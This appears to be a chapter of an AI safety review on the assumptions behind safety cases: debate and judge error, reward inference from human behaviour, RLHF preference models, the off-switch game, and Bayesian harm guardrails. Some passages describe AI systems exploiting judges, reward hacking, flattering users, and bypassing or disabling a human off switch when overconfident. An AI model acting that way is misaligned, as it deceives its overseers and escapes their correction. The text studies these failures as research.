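In prover-estimator debate, Alice loses if her argument is unstable, whether the claim is true or false. This limits the damage to safety, because the company would get no answer rather than a false one, although a system that seldom answers wouldn't be very useful. AISI's *Cognitive Science*, a list of research priorities, suggests testing stability by making small changes to the inputs of a protocol with human participants and seeing how the result changes. It also notes that nobody had tried prover-estimator debate with people.

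Buhl and colleagues conclude that their argument isn't strong with current techniques. They expect getting good human input to be one of the hardest parts, and hope that better tools, better-chosen judges, and rules that let debaters block misleading questions will help.

### When the judge is wrong

*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) points out that formal work on debate treats human judgements as defining what is correct. The theorems about debate therefore don't show how much harm a mistaken judge does. If people wrongly believe that 17 flawed papers are sound, a debate that reaches the same conclusion counts as a complete success under the theorems.

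Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, proposed the weaker assumption that people are wrong on some unknown fraction ε of questions. The protocol should then check whether errors on that fraction could reverse the answer and, if they could, report that the answer is uncertain. Suppose people are wrong about at most 4 of the 99 papers. If they accept 66, at least 62 support the claim, which is still a majority. If they accept 52, the true number could be as low as 48, which is not a majority, so the protocol shouldn't give a verdict.

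This assumption is easier to believe than one that requires people to be right every time. But someone still has to choose ε, and Wei Dai asked Irving how to do that. Like the monitor's error rate, ε is an average over a distribution of questions, and a dishonest debater may be able to steer towards the questions the judge gets wrong.

In Zhang and colleagues' model, a human puts a series of checks to a single AI system, and both can make mistakes, so the human may accept a false claim or reject a true one. Suppose each check exposes a false claim half the time, and the human carries out one check in 20 incorrectly. A false claim then passes each check with a probability of at most 0.55, and eight checks bring the chance of accepting it below 1 per cent. But even if the AI system answers every question well, the lower bound on the chance of accepting a true claim is only 0.95^8, or about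 66 per cent. Adding checks therefore improves protection against false claims but gives the human more opportunities to reject true ones. The model's user has to supply both error rates, which may be as hard to determine as the truth of the claim when a person is judging difficult arguments.

A judge's errors can do more damage during training, when the debaters are still learning what the judge accepts. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, November 2026) models this. In each round, the debaters propose an answer and produce a debate, and the judge rules on whether the debate proves the answer. The debaters never find out whether the answer was true. Let d be the number of mistakes that the best deterministic learner makes in the worst case if the judge always rules correctly. For every d, there are problems in which k false rulings force every learner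 to make a number of mistakes proportional to d × k.

In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the correct label after each guess except in k corrupted rounds, the number of mistakes is about k plus terms that grow more slowly. With d = 100 and 50 false rulings, and ignoring constants, debate could lead to 5,000 mistakes, compared with about 220 for ordinary learning. Each false ruling can add about as many mistakes as learning the whole problem again. If 1 per cent of rulings were false, a d of 100 would be enough to make the guarantee worthless.

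This result applies to the worst problems, and many real ones may be easier. It also concerns debaters who cooperate to learn the truth, whereas debaters in most proposals oppose each other and may do worse. Lechner and colleagues constructed a case in which opposing debaters get half of all questions wrong, however long they train, while cooperating debaters make at most one mistake.

Konstantinos Voudouris, Kristin Witte and Elif Akata argued in a 2026 paper on judge hacking that judges' systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, and that juries of diverse judges might reduce the risk. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) describe the argument and test parts of it in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. If each judge is wrong 20 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, a majority of three is wrong about 10 per cent of the time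 and a majority of seven about 3 per cent. If all the judges share the same bias, adding more of them does not correct it. According to Carro and colleagues, Voudouris and co-authors also consider it crucial that a jury judge reliably on the worst claims a dishonest debater can reach, and not just on average.

### Experiments with people

Carro and colleagues tested whether debate helps judges who start out with false beliefs. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten scientific and technical subjects that most people know little about. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one statement, in three turns of up to 100 words. About half the human judges began with a correct general belief about the subject and half with a false one. For example, a judge who thinks that supersonic aircraft never existed is likely to believe a false statement about how the United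 States regulated them.

The study collected 507 human judgements in five conditions. Its best-known result, a rise in accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent, comes from only one condition, in which each person judged one debate alone.

| What the judges did | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Read a debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Questioned one AI system that defended one answer | 51.3% | 48.8% |
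| Read a debate, then answered a related question | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Read a debate, then voted as a group | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Read a debate, then voted with weights for confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

Reading a debate alone and both kinds of voting produced statistically significant gains. The voting results reuse judgements from other conditions. Groups that discussed the debate afterwards did not improve, going from 63.0 to 62.2 per cent.

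The experiment supports the claim that debate can correct people's false beliefs, which matters because a judge's bias would otherwise enter training. It gives much less support to the claim that human error is small. Each question had two possible answers, so guessing would be wrong half the time, and judges were still wrong on 42 per cent of questions after the debate. If each judge independently had a 57.6 per cent chance of being right on every question, a majority vote would need about 115 judges to be 95 per cent reliable. On questions where most people are wrong, adding judges would make the majority more likely to give the wrong answer.

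Confidence was a more practical guide to whether judges were right. Among people who read a debate alone or before a group discussion, 61.3 per cent were right afterwards. Among those who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100, 75 per cent were right, but only 28 per cent of people were that confident. A training process could use only the confident judgements, but debaters might then learn to make judges confident rather than accurate.

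The debates were also much easier than those a safety case is meant to cover. The questions needed specialised knowledge but little reasoning, and the researchers assigned each debater a position instead of letting a dishonest debater look for the judge's weaknesses. The researchers wrote the statements, and no subject experts checked them.

Earlier experiments that seemed more encouraging often gave one side information that the other lacked. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, let the debaters read a story but hid it from the judges, so a debate could give the judges facts they were missing. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, reanalysed earlier work on simple methods of oversight and found that the good results were probably due in part to human evaluators knowing things the models did not.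 They expect this advantage to shrink as models improve, so success with older models may be weak evidence of how judges will perform when they know less than the debaters about everything.

### Replacing people with simulated judges

Carro and colleagues ran the same debates with AI judges, chosen to be weaker than the debaters, and collected more than 75,000 decisions. The following results are for judges whose beliefs the researchers had not tried to influence.

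| AI judge | Correct before debate | Correct after debate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the gain for GPT-5.2 and the loss for Gemma were statistically significant. Most of the models were far more accurate than the people, probably because their training data contained the facts, and this left little room for improvement.

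The researchers also instructed models to start from a true or a false general belief, as the human judges did. Debate strengthened whichever belief Claude Sonnet 4 started with. Its accuracy rose from 91 to 93 per cent when that belief was true and fell from 13 to 8 per cent when it was false. Gemini 2.5 Pro's overall accuracy rose from 50 to 60 per cent. These models may partly have been following the instruction to hold a belief, so the comparison with people who really held one is imperfect.

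The results are directly relevant to the assumption that a simulated judge matches the human. A model trained to give the same verdicts as people on a sample of questions could still be a poor substitute for them, because debate training depends on how the judge responds to arguments. If an argument would change a person's verdict but not the simulation's, training will reward the wrong debater. To test the assumption, developers would have to show people and the simulation the same debates, including ones in which a debater has learned to exploit the simulation.

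The developer could also give up on imitating human judges and use the AI judge because it is more accurate. They then wouldn't need to show that it matches humans, but they would have to show that its own systematic errors are small on questions that people can't check.

Panels of AI judges didn't solve the problem. Going from three judges to seven brought no significant gain. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, their accuracy fell from 49 to 44 per cent. In panels without a consensus rule, copies in the minority gave up a correct view 26 per cent of the time and a false one 18 per cent of the time. Panels of seven judges drawn from five models did improve through discussion, from 58 to 64 per cent. But the researchers had also given those judges different personas, so it isn't clear which kind of diversity helped.

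Earlier work by Khan and colleagues had already found that human judges did better than AI judges under every protocol they tried. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), Kenton, Siegel and colleagues used AI models as stand-ins for human judges. They found that when the debaters had no private information, debate wasn't consistently better than letting the judge answer directly. Carro and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, which found that debate helps only when the debaters are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

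Those experiments used models that had already been trained, while the safety case is about training, which gives debaters many opportunities to discover what a judge gets wrong. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) studies models trained using their own judgements of answers, without a reference solution. This training relies on the assumption that a model's verdict on an answer tracks whether the answer is correct. Zhou found that the assumption fails, and that the models' answers became more convincing without becoming more correct.

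Researchers at Google DeepMind reported in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) that training two models to debate before an AI judge reduced exploitation of the judge. When they trained a single model on the judge's rewards, its rewards kept rising without a matching improvement in its answers. In another 2026 study, by Wells and colleagues, debate training with a weaker AI judge improved mathematical reasoning, but the debaters still learned to exploit the judge.

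The DeepMind researchers used mathematics problems with known answers, so they could see when the judge was wrong. Many questions in safety research have no known answers. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that people make systematic errors on these questions, and that debate may not work on them because nobody has a good method for combining pieces of evidence that depend on one another. In the example of the 99 papers, 40 might use the same faulty data set. A judge who reads them one at a time could find each convincing, and the majority would look large enough to pass the test for sensitivity.

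## Assumptions about how human behaviour reveals preferences

Debate relies on people's verdicts, but other methods are used to try to infer what people want from what they do. A system that imitated the company's engineer would copy the engineer's mistakes, whereas one that had correctly inferred what the engineer was trying to achieve could avoid them. The standard technique for inferring goals is inverse reinforcement learning, which searches for a reward function that would explain the observed behaviour.

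Suppose the engineer approves a change that exposes customers' data. The engineer may not care about privacy, or may care a great deal and have misread the code. A learner can't choose between these explanations without a behavioural model, which is a rule for how wants produce actions. The claim that a real person fits the model is a bridging assumption.

### The Boltzmann-rational model

The Boltzmann-rational model, a common model of behaviour, assumes that people usually choose better options and make serious mistakes less often than minor ones. The probability of an action is proportional to exp(β × value), where β measures how reliably the person chooses well. When β is zero, choices are random, and when it is very high, the person almost always picks the best option.

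With two options whose values differ by d, the person picks the better one with probability 1/(1 + e^(−βd)). If d is 1, the probability is 73 per cent when β is 1 and 88 per cent when β is 2. A learner uses the same formula to infer d from how often the person picks each option. Suppose the engineer picks a secure design over an insecure one 73 per cent of the time. Learners that assume a β of 1 or 2 both conclude that the engineer prefers the secure design, but the first infers a difference of 1 and the second a difference of 0.5.

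So a wrong β is harmless if it is wrong by the same factor for every decision. But people are more careful about some decisions than others. Suppose security is worth 1 to the engineer, who judges it with a β of 1, while tidy code is worth only 0.5 but is so easy to recognise that β is 3. The engineer then picks the tidier of two equally secure designs 82 per cent of the time. A learner that assumes a β of 1 throughout infers that tidiness is worth 1.5, so it will choose an insecure, tidy design over a secure, messy one.

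An unmodelled bias can reverse the preference a learner infers. Suppose the engineer values a thorough fix 0.5 more than a quick one, with a β of 1, but the review tool always lists the quick fix first and the engineer treats the first item as if it were worth 1 more. The engineer then picks the thorough fix 38 per cent of the time, and the learner concludes that the quick fix is better by 0.5. More records will make the learner more confident in this error. Someone who knew about the bias could shuffle the list, which would raise the figure to about 60 per cent and lead the learner to rank the thorough fix higher.

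A learner can also be wrong about which options the person had. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys the flashy one of two packages because they can't properly evaluate the cheaper one. A robot that doesn't realise this wrongly infers that the shopper values flashy packaging. In the most extreme case, the robot mistakes the person's best available option for the worst and infers roughly the opposite of the true reward. Other errors about the options do much less damage, so a designer who is unsure what the options were may be able to choose the assumption that would do less harm if wrong.

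Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people with various biases and found that some biases made preferences easier to infer for a learner that knew about them. Wrongly assuming Boltzmann rationality harmed learning far more than the biases themselves did.

### Why simplicity cannot separate wants from mistakes

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argued that we can't infer both a person's preferences and the right behavioural model from their behaviour, even if we favour simple explanations. If so, we can't avoid choosing a behavioural model by learning it together with the preferences.

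One formal model represents a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns any reward function into a policy (a rule for acting in every situation). The planner contains all the person's skill and biases. A pair (p, R) is an explanation of the person's policy π if p(R) = π. Every reward function is part of some explanation, because a planner can ignore the reward and always return π.

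Occam's razor ought to exclude such silly explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure complexity by the length of the shortest program that produces the pair, and consider three explanations of the engineer's behaviour:

- The engineer wants nothing, and the planner returns π whatever the reward.
- The engineer wants to do exactly what π prescribes at each moment, and always picks the action with the highest immediate reward.
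- The engineer wants to avoid exactly those actions, and always picks the one with the lowest immediate reward.

A short program can build each of these three pairs from π. No pair can be much simpler than π, because applying p to R produces π, so these three are among the simplest possible explanations. A short program can also turn the true pair into one with both the reward and the planner reversed. This reversed pair describes an engineer who wants the opposite of everything the real one wants and is correspondingly bad at getting it. It predicts the same behaviour as the true pair and is about as simple.

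The proof assumes the learner knows the environment perfectly and knows what the person would do in every situation. This makes the result stronger, because further observation can't help. The proof also assumes a "reasonable" programming language, in which operations such as reversing a reward function take little code. Without this condition the result can fail, since someone could invent a language that expresses the true pair in a single character.

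Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture one important step, that the true pair is substantially more complex than the silly ones. They support it by pointing out how much detail an account of human bias needs. In one experiment, irrelevant numbers had a larger effect on what people would pay for chocolate than on what they would pay for wine, and a correct planner would have to reproduce that difference. People also disagree about what is rational, so π alone may not determine which explanation is reasonable.

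The conjecture matters because pairs that are "about as simple" as each other can still differ greatly in probability. A standard simplicity prior halves a hypothesis's probability for each extra bit, so if reversing the true pair adds ten bits, the true pair is about 1,000 times more probable than its reverse. The theorem allows a gap of this size in either direction. But if the true pair takes 1,000 bits more than the silly ones, the prior favours the silly ones by a factor of 2^1,000.

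Critics have suggested other measures of simplicity. Counting running time as well as program length doesn't help if the planner can read the reward function's code. Limiting the complexity of only the reward or only the planner fails too, because each silly explanation has one very simple part. Requiring the reward and the planner to be similarly complex excludes all three silly explanations, but it doesn't exclude a combination that uses one of them in some situations and another in the rest.

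A more promising reply is to look inside the person. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who calls a bet at poker. She may want money and think her cards are better than Bob's, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and think his are better. If Alice were a program, her code might show whether she estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's confidence. But we would have to know that a variable named "cards" really represented cards. We would therefore have to choose an abstraction map for a brain, just as we do for a neural network.

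People do infer one another's preferences, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share normative assumptions, which are assumptions about what counts as a reasonable want or a mistake. Behaviour alone can't establish these assumptions. An example would be that people usually choose well when they have time and understand the options. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem doesn't rule out that a learner given a few such assumptions could infer the rest. In 2019 Rohin Shah and colleagues tried to learn people's biases from their behaviour on similar tasks, and concluded that this is difficult without prior knowledge.

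### Which errors reward inference tolerates

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) worked out how much error is tolerable in three common behavioural models, given unlimited data. They distinguish between learning a reward function with the right best policies and learning one that ranks all policies correctly.

| Assumed model | Errors that preserve the best policies | Errors that preserve the full ranking |
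|---|---|---|
| The person always acts optimally | None | None |
| Boltzmann-rational | Any, if every action is possible and the best ones are the most likely | A wrong β |
| Maximal causal entropy (the person seeks reward but also acts as unpredictably as possible) | No simple description | A wrong weight on unpredictability |

The Boltzmann model is fairly robust to error if we only want the best policies in the environment where we watched the person. The engineer who judged tidiness with a higher β meets that condition, and the error appeared only in a new kind of choice.

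All three models need the right discount factor and the right account of what each action leads to. In 2022, Skalse and Abate expected a nearly correct discount factor to give a nearly correct ranking of policies, but in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) they proved that it may not. They measure the distance between reward functions on a scale where 0 means the same ranking, 1 means the opposite ranking, and 0.5 means the two are roughly unrelated. However small the error in the discount factor, the learned reward function can be about 0.5 from the true one.

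Suppose the engineer can deploy a program now, which is worth 0, or test it today and deploy it tomorrow. One reward function gives 1 for testing and 0 for deploying tomorrow. Another gives 199 for testing and −200 for deploying tomorrow. With a discount factor of 0.99, testing first is worth 1 under both functions, since 199 − 0.99 × 200 = 1, so we can't tell from the engineer's behaviour which function is right. With a factor of 0.999, testing first is still worth 1 under the first function, but it is worth −0.8 under the second, which is worse than deploying now.

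Errors about the environment have a similar effect. In an example adapted from Skalse and Abate, a person who tries to step right on a slippery floor moves right, up-right or down-right with equal probability. One reward function gives 1 for each of these moves. Another gives −1 for moving straight right and 2 for each diagonal, which also averages 1. On a dry floor, where the person always moves straight, the first function gives 1 for stepping right and the second gives −1.

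Small errors in the observed behaviour can matter too. With a β of 1, someone who values A 0.01 more than B picks A 50.25 per cent of the time, and someone with the opposite preference picks it 49.75 per cent of the time. Telling them apart with 95 per cent confidence would take over 100,000 observed choices. Confusing them is fairly harmless, because neither person cares much which option they get. But Skalse and Abate show that excluding small reward functions doesn't solve the problem, because a function can be large mainly through rewards that cancel out, like the 199 and −200.

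These are worst cases, and it would be strange to think that anyone had a reward of 199 for testing followed by a penalty of 200 for deploying. A developer could exclude such reward functions, but would then have to assume that the true one is among those left, which is the realizability assumption again. Observing people in several environments can also help. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review that connects this work with economists' models of choice, describes a proof that a learned reward transfers to new environments if the observed ones are varied enough, even if the learner can't identify the reward completely.

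Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reached a more hopeful conclusion. They also constructed tiny biases that cause large errors, but only by changing the person's behaviour at exactly the actions in the data. They then proved that the expected squared error in the reward's parameters is at most 2/c times the average divergence between the assumed and real behaviour, where c measures how strongly the data favour the best-fitting parameters. The bound requires log-concavity, which roughly means that once an action starts to become less attractive as a reward grows, it never becomes more attractive again.

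Even a linear bound can be too large to guarantee much. For someone who discounts the future too heavily, Hong and colleagues bound the divergence by 2|A|R/((1 − γ₁)(1 − γ₂)) times the difference between the two discount factors, γ₁ and γ₂, where |A| is the number of actions and R is the largest reward. With four actions, a largest reward of 1, and discount factors of 0.99 and 0.98, the bound is 400.

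Their experimental results were better than that. They simulated biased people in small grid worlds and in Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft. They also recorded ten real players, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before reaching the landing pad. As the assumed model moved from near-perfect play towards the behaviour of these players, the error in the inferred reward fell steadily.

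This is useful evidence that ordinary biases needn't cause disasters. But the learner had to infer only one number, such as the position of the landing pad, so it couldn't add 199 to one step and subtract 200 from the next. The experiments therefore don't show what would happen with a reward function rich enough to describe what an engineer wants from a software project.

### Preference models for language models

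Developers of language models use a similar assumption in reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, and developers fit a reward model to the comparisons, then train the language model to give answers that score well. They usually use the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that the two answers have scores r₁ and r₂ and that people prefer the first with probability 1/(1 + e^(−(r₁ − r₂))). This is the Boltzmann formula for two options with β set to 1.

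*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) lists ways in which people violate this assumption. Someone may prefer A to B for accuracy, B to C for clarity and C to A for brevity, and no scores can reproduce that cycle. People also differ from one another, and pairwise comparisons can hide how they differ. Suppose half the raters rank three answers A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A. Every comparison is then a tie, as it would be if half ranked them B, A, C and half C, A, B. Everyone's second choice is B in the first case and A in the second, but only rankings of all three answers would reveal this.

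Fitting one set of scores to people who disagree also amounts to choosing a voting rule. According to *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026), the best-fitting scores rank answers in the same order as the Borda count, which ranks each answer by its average success against the others. Suppose 60 per cent of people rank the answers A, B, C and 40 per cent rank them B, C, A. A majority prefers A to B. But if people compare every pair equally often, B wins 70 per cent of its comparisons and A only 60 per cent, so B gets the highest score. Without C in the data, A would get the highest score. The developer can reweight the comparisons so that the scores follow the majority, but that means choosing a different voting rule. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) makes the general point that pooled comparisons don't reveal a neutral "human preference".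 Direct preference optimisation, which skips the separate reward model, has the same problem.

The fitted scores can even rank the wrong group of answers higher. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), a paper about models that tell users what they want to hear, gives an example with answers a and b in one group and c and d in the other. If the Bradley-Terry assumption held, the average log-odds that people prefer the first group would equal the first group's average score minus the second's. In the example, the average log-odds are positive, mainly because people prefer b to d 98 per cent of the time, but the fitted score gap is negative. The negative gap has some basis, since people choose the first group in only about 48 per cent of comparisons between the groups. The log-odds and the score gap have opposite signs because no set of scores matches the preferences.

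*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) proposes changing the rationality parameter β for individual comparisons instead of treating every departure from the model as the same kind of noise. Lowering β gives less weight to a judgement that is probably biased, but it can't reverse the bias. Someone still has to decide which judgements to distrust, and that decision is a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann described.

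### The off-switch game

An agent that has estimated what a person wants must also decide when to let that person overrule it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models an agent that aims to maximise a human's utility but is unsure what that utility is. The agent can act without consulting the human, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the human decide.

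Suppose the action is worth +1 with probability 0.9 and −1 with probability 0.1, and switching off is worth 0. Acting at once is worth 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 on average. A human who knows the action's value and never errs will allow it when it is good and stop it when it is bad, so deferring to the human is worth 0.9 on average.

Now suppose the human makes the wrong decision with probability p, a simplification close to one in *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025). The human allows a good action with probability 1 − p and a bad one with probability p, so deferring is worth

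0.9 × (1 − p) − 0.1 × p = 0.9 − p.

Deferring is therefore better only if p is below 0.1. With these stakes, the agent should defer only if the human is less likely than the agent to be wrong. An agent that is 99 per cent sure the action is good will bypass any human who errs more than 1 per cent of the time. Greater possible harm favours deference. If the bad outcome is worth −5 instead of −1, acting is worth 0.4 and deferring is worth 0.9 − 1.4p, so the agent defers if p is below about 0.36.

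Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that an agent never loses by deferring to a perfectly rational human, and strictly gains if it thinks the action could be either good or bad. For imperfect humans they used the Boltzmann model, in which people err less when more is at stake, so high stakes favour deference. With a β of 2, a human choosing whether to allow an action worth 1 or −1 or switch the agent off errs 12 per cent of the time, and the agent in the example would not defer. If the action is worth 2 or −2, the error rate falls to about 2 per cent, and the agent defers. This supports deferring to real people on important decisions only if they err less on them, which is doubtful when the decision is unfamiliar or someone is trying to mislead them.

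If the agent's beliefs about the action's value follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of deferring over the better of the other two options is

σ² × S − |μ| × C.

S is the average rate at which the human becomes more likely to allow the action as its value rises, and C is the probability that the human overrules the agent's best guess. As the agent becomes more certain, σ² shrinks and the first term disappears. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car has the information to choose the right action and the toddler doesn't, so giving the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible.

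### When the agent's beliefs are wrong

The agent acts on its own estimates of these probabilities, which may be wrong. Suppose an action is good 90 per cent of the time and the human errs 5 per cent of the time, but the agent is 99.9 per cent sure the action is good. It will bypass the human and average 0.8 instead of 0.85, and nobody can stop it in the one case in ten when the action is harmful. Too little confidence can also lower the average. If the agent thinks the same action has an even chance of being good and the human errs 30 per cent of the time, it will defer to the human and average 0.6 instead of 0.8.

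Errors in reward inference are likely to make an agent overconfident. The learner that watched the engineer accept whatever came first on the list became more certain of the wrong preference with every record, and such an agent would also become less willing to let the engineer correct it. Ryan Carey's "Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework" (2017) makes this objection formally, with examples where errors in the agent's set of possible reward functions remove its incentive to obey a shutdown command.

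*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that an agent facing an imperfectly rational human defers only if it is uncertain. Uncertainty isn't sufficient, since the agent in the first example is uncertain and still bypasses a human who errs 20 per cent of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues noted that the human is the agent's only source of information in their game. If the agent could disable the switch and then run a test that revealed the action's value, it would get 0.9 whatever the value of p.

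*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) proved that even perfect rationality isn't enough when the human and the agent see different things. Suppose a company's agent wants to delete some files. Only the agent knows whether a backup exists, and only the engineer knows whether a client needs the files. There is a 50% chance of a backup and, independently, a 50% chance that a client needs the files. Deletion is worth −3 if the files are needed and have no backup, and 1 otherwise.

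In the best joint plan, the agent asks when there is no backup and goes ahead without asking when there is one, and the engineer refuses whenever the client needs the files. If the agent also asked when there was a backup, the engineer would block half of the harmless deletions. This plan is worth 0.75 on average, compared with 0.5 for the best plan that never bypasses the engineer. The agent bypasses the engineer even though both want the same thing and neither makes a mistake. If the agent could prove to the engineer that a backup existed, it would have no reason to bypass the engineer.

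### What remains of the case for deference

A weaker conclusion still holds despite these objections. An agent gains by deferring if its uncertainty is well calibrated, the human is reliable enough on the decision in question, and no private observation or other source of information makes the human's decision less useful. This gives developers a reason not to train agents to be overconfident. *The Veto Variable* (2026) conjectures that real agents usually behave as if their goals were settled, in which case the argument for deference wouldn't apply to them. It acknowledges rival views, including Paul Christiano's suggestion that rewarding deference in training could make it a stable trait.

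Carey drew a different lesson, that obedience to a shutdown command should rest on weaker assumptions than the agent's whole prior being right, for example that one small, verified component works. Other researchers have tried to remove the dependence on uncertainty. *The Oversight Game* (2025) describes a framework by Nayebi in which the agent's utilities are lexicographic, meaning that it compares options by the most important criterion first and considers the next only to break ties. An agent that ranks respect for the off switch above its task will defer regardless of how confident it is or how often the human errs.

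In the numerical example, such an agent would defer to a human who errs 30 per cent of the time and accept an average of 0.6 instead of 0.8. A developer may think the lower average is acceptable in return for being able to stop the agent when its estimate of 0.9 is wrong. The developer no longer has to assume that the agent models the human correctly, but must show that training produced an agent with this ranking and that the agent recognises every way of bypassing the switch.

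## Assumptions about the environment and the world model

A developer who can't be sure what goals an agent has, or whether it will defer, can put a guardrail between the agent and the world. This is a program that estimates how likely each proposed action is to cause harm and blocks the action if the estimate is too high. The estimates require a world model, a description of the environment that predicts the effects of the agent's actions. Any guarantee then depends on how well that model fits the real environment.

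### A bound on harm from many theories

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, assume that nobody knows the right model. They start with a possibly infinite list of theories. Each theory has a prior probability and gives probabilities for what the system will observe and for whether an action will cause harm. A theory's posterior probability is proportional to its prior multiplied by the probability it gave to the observed data.

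Suppose the company's agent proposes to reorganise a database, and three theories are still in play.

| Theory | Posterior | Probability of harm | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: nothing else uses the old layout | 0.90 | 0.001 | 0.0009 |
| B: a billing program uses it | 0.09 | 0.2 | 0.018 |
| C: the backup system uses it | 0.01 | 0.9 | 0.009 |

Averaging over the theories gives a 2.8 per cent chance of harm. If B is true, this is too low by a factor of seven. Bengio and colleagues instead pick the theory with the largest product of posterior probability and probability of harm, and call this theory cautious but plausible. Here that theory is B, so the estimate is 20 per cent.

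They prove that, after some point, the cautious theory gives a harm probability at least as high as the true theory's if the observations are independent draws from one distribution, the theories are all different, and the true theory is on the list with a prior above zero. Under these conditions, the true theory's posterior approaches 1 and eventually exceeds every rival's. A rival can then have a larger product of posterior and harm probability only if it gives a higher probability of harm.

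The company can't tell from the theorem when it has reached that point. If C is true, it hasn't, because 20 per cent is far below 90.

An agent's observations are also rarely independent, since each action affects what the agent sees next. The posterior of the true theory may then never approach 1, but with probability at least 1 − δ, it never drops below δ times the theory's prior. The guardrail can therefore keep every theory that isn't too improbable and use the highest harm probability among them. Bengio and colleagues rank the theories by posterior and keep each one whose posterior is at least α times the combined posterior of itself and all the theories ranked above it. If α is less than δ times the true theory's prior, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory is always among those kept, and the estimate is never below the true probability of harm.

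If the true theory has a prior of 0.01 and δ is 0.05, α must be below 0.0005. All three theories in the table then remain, and the estimate is 90 per cent. The guardrail would block the change even though the change is almost harmless under the most probable theory.

The company also has to choose α without knowing which theory is true, so it needs a lower bound on the true theory's prior. If the true theory has a long description, its prior may be so small that the guardrail has to keep almost every theory that the data haven't completely ruled out.

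### The exploding machine

Bengio and colleagues tested their guardrails on a simulated gambling machine with ten levers. Each lever has ten features that are on or off, and its average payout is the number of its "on" features that are also on in a hidden pattern. There are 1,024 possible patterns, all equally likely at the start. The machine explodes if a payout exceeds a threshold, so an agent that seeks high payouts also risks an explosion. For each guardrail, the researchers ran 10,000 episodes of at most 25 pulls.

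One guardrail used the true pattern, which would not normally be available to it. It almost eliminated explosions when it allowed only very small risks, but explosions were common when it allowed a risk of up to 10 per cent per pull. Twenty-five pulls at 10 per cent each would give a 93 per cent chance of at least one explosion.

The performance of the guardrail that kept a list of theories depended heavily on α. With α close to 1, it rejected few levers and the machine often exploded. With α close to 0, it rejected almost everything, so there were few explosions and little reward. At intermediate values, it did roughly as well as averaging over the theories. For 95 per cent confidence, the theorem requires an α below 0.05/1,024, or about 0.00005, which is near the 0 end of the range, where the guardrail was least useful.

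The hidden pattern was always one of the 1,024 candidates, so the experiment measures the downside of caution only when the true theory is among those considered. It can't show what happens when the true theory is missing.

### Whether the condition is as hard to check as safety itself

Showing that the true theory is on the list seems to require knowing every way an action could cause harm. Anyone who knew that could judge the action directly and wouldn't need the theorem.

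This objection is too strong, because the company doesn't need to know which theory is true. A mechanic can list fifty possible causes of a fault, be confident that the right one is among them, and then run tests to find it. The company's list could even include every theory that a computer program can express, as the help-seeking imitator's list of models can, but then nobody could calculate the posteriors, and the true theory's prior might be tiny.

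A shorter list of theories makes the calculation feasible, but the company then has to justify what it left out. The objection is much more convincing here because each theory has to give a probability for everything the system might observe, including what people and the agent will do. The computer that runs the guardrail is also part of the world being described, so it can hardly hold a complete description of that world.

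Data can't settle some of these questions either. For example, one theory may predict when harm occurs and another when someone records it, and the two make identical predictions as long as the records are accurate. Bengio and colleagues show that with a small enough α, both theories probably stay on the list until recording first fails. If the first theory counts tampering with the records as harmful, the guardrail could block the first attempt at tampering, but only if someone put a theory with the right concept of harm on the list.

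### Learning when every theory is false

Bengio and colleagues note that if no theory is true and the data are independent, the posterior concentrates on the theories closest to the truth, meaning those with the smallest relative entropy. Relative entropy measures how much worse a theory's predictions are than the truth's, on average. Such guarantees are useful when average error is what matters, as with the imitator that was nearly right about the engineer, but much less useful for a rare danger.

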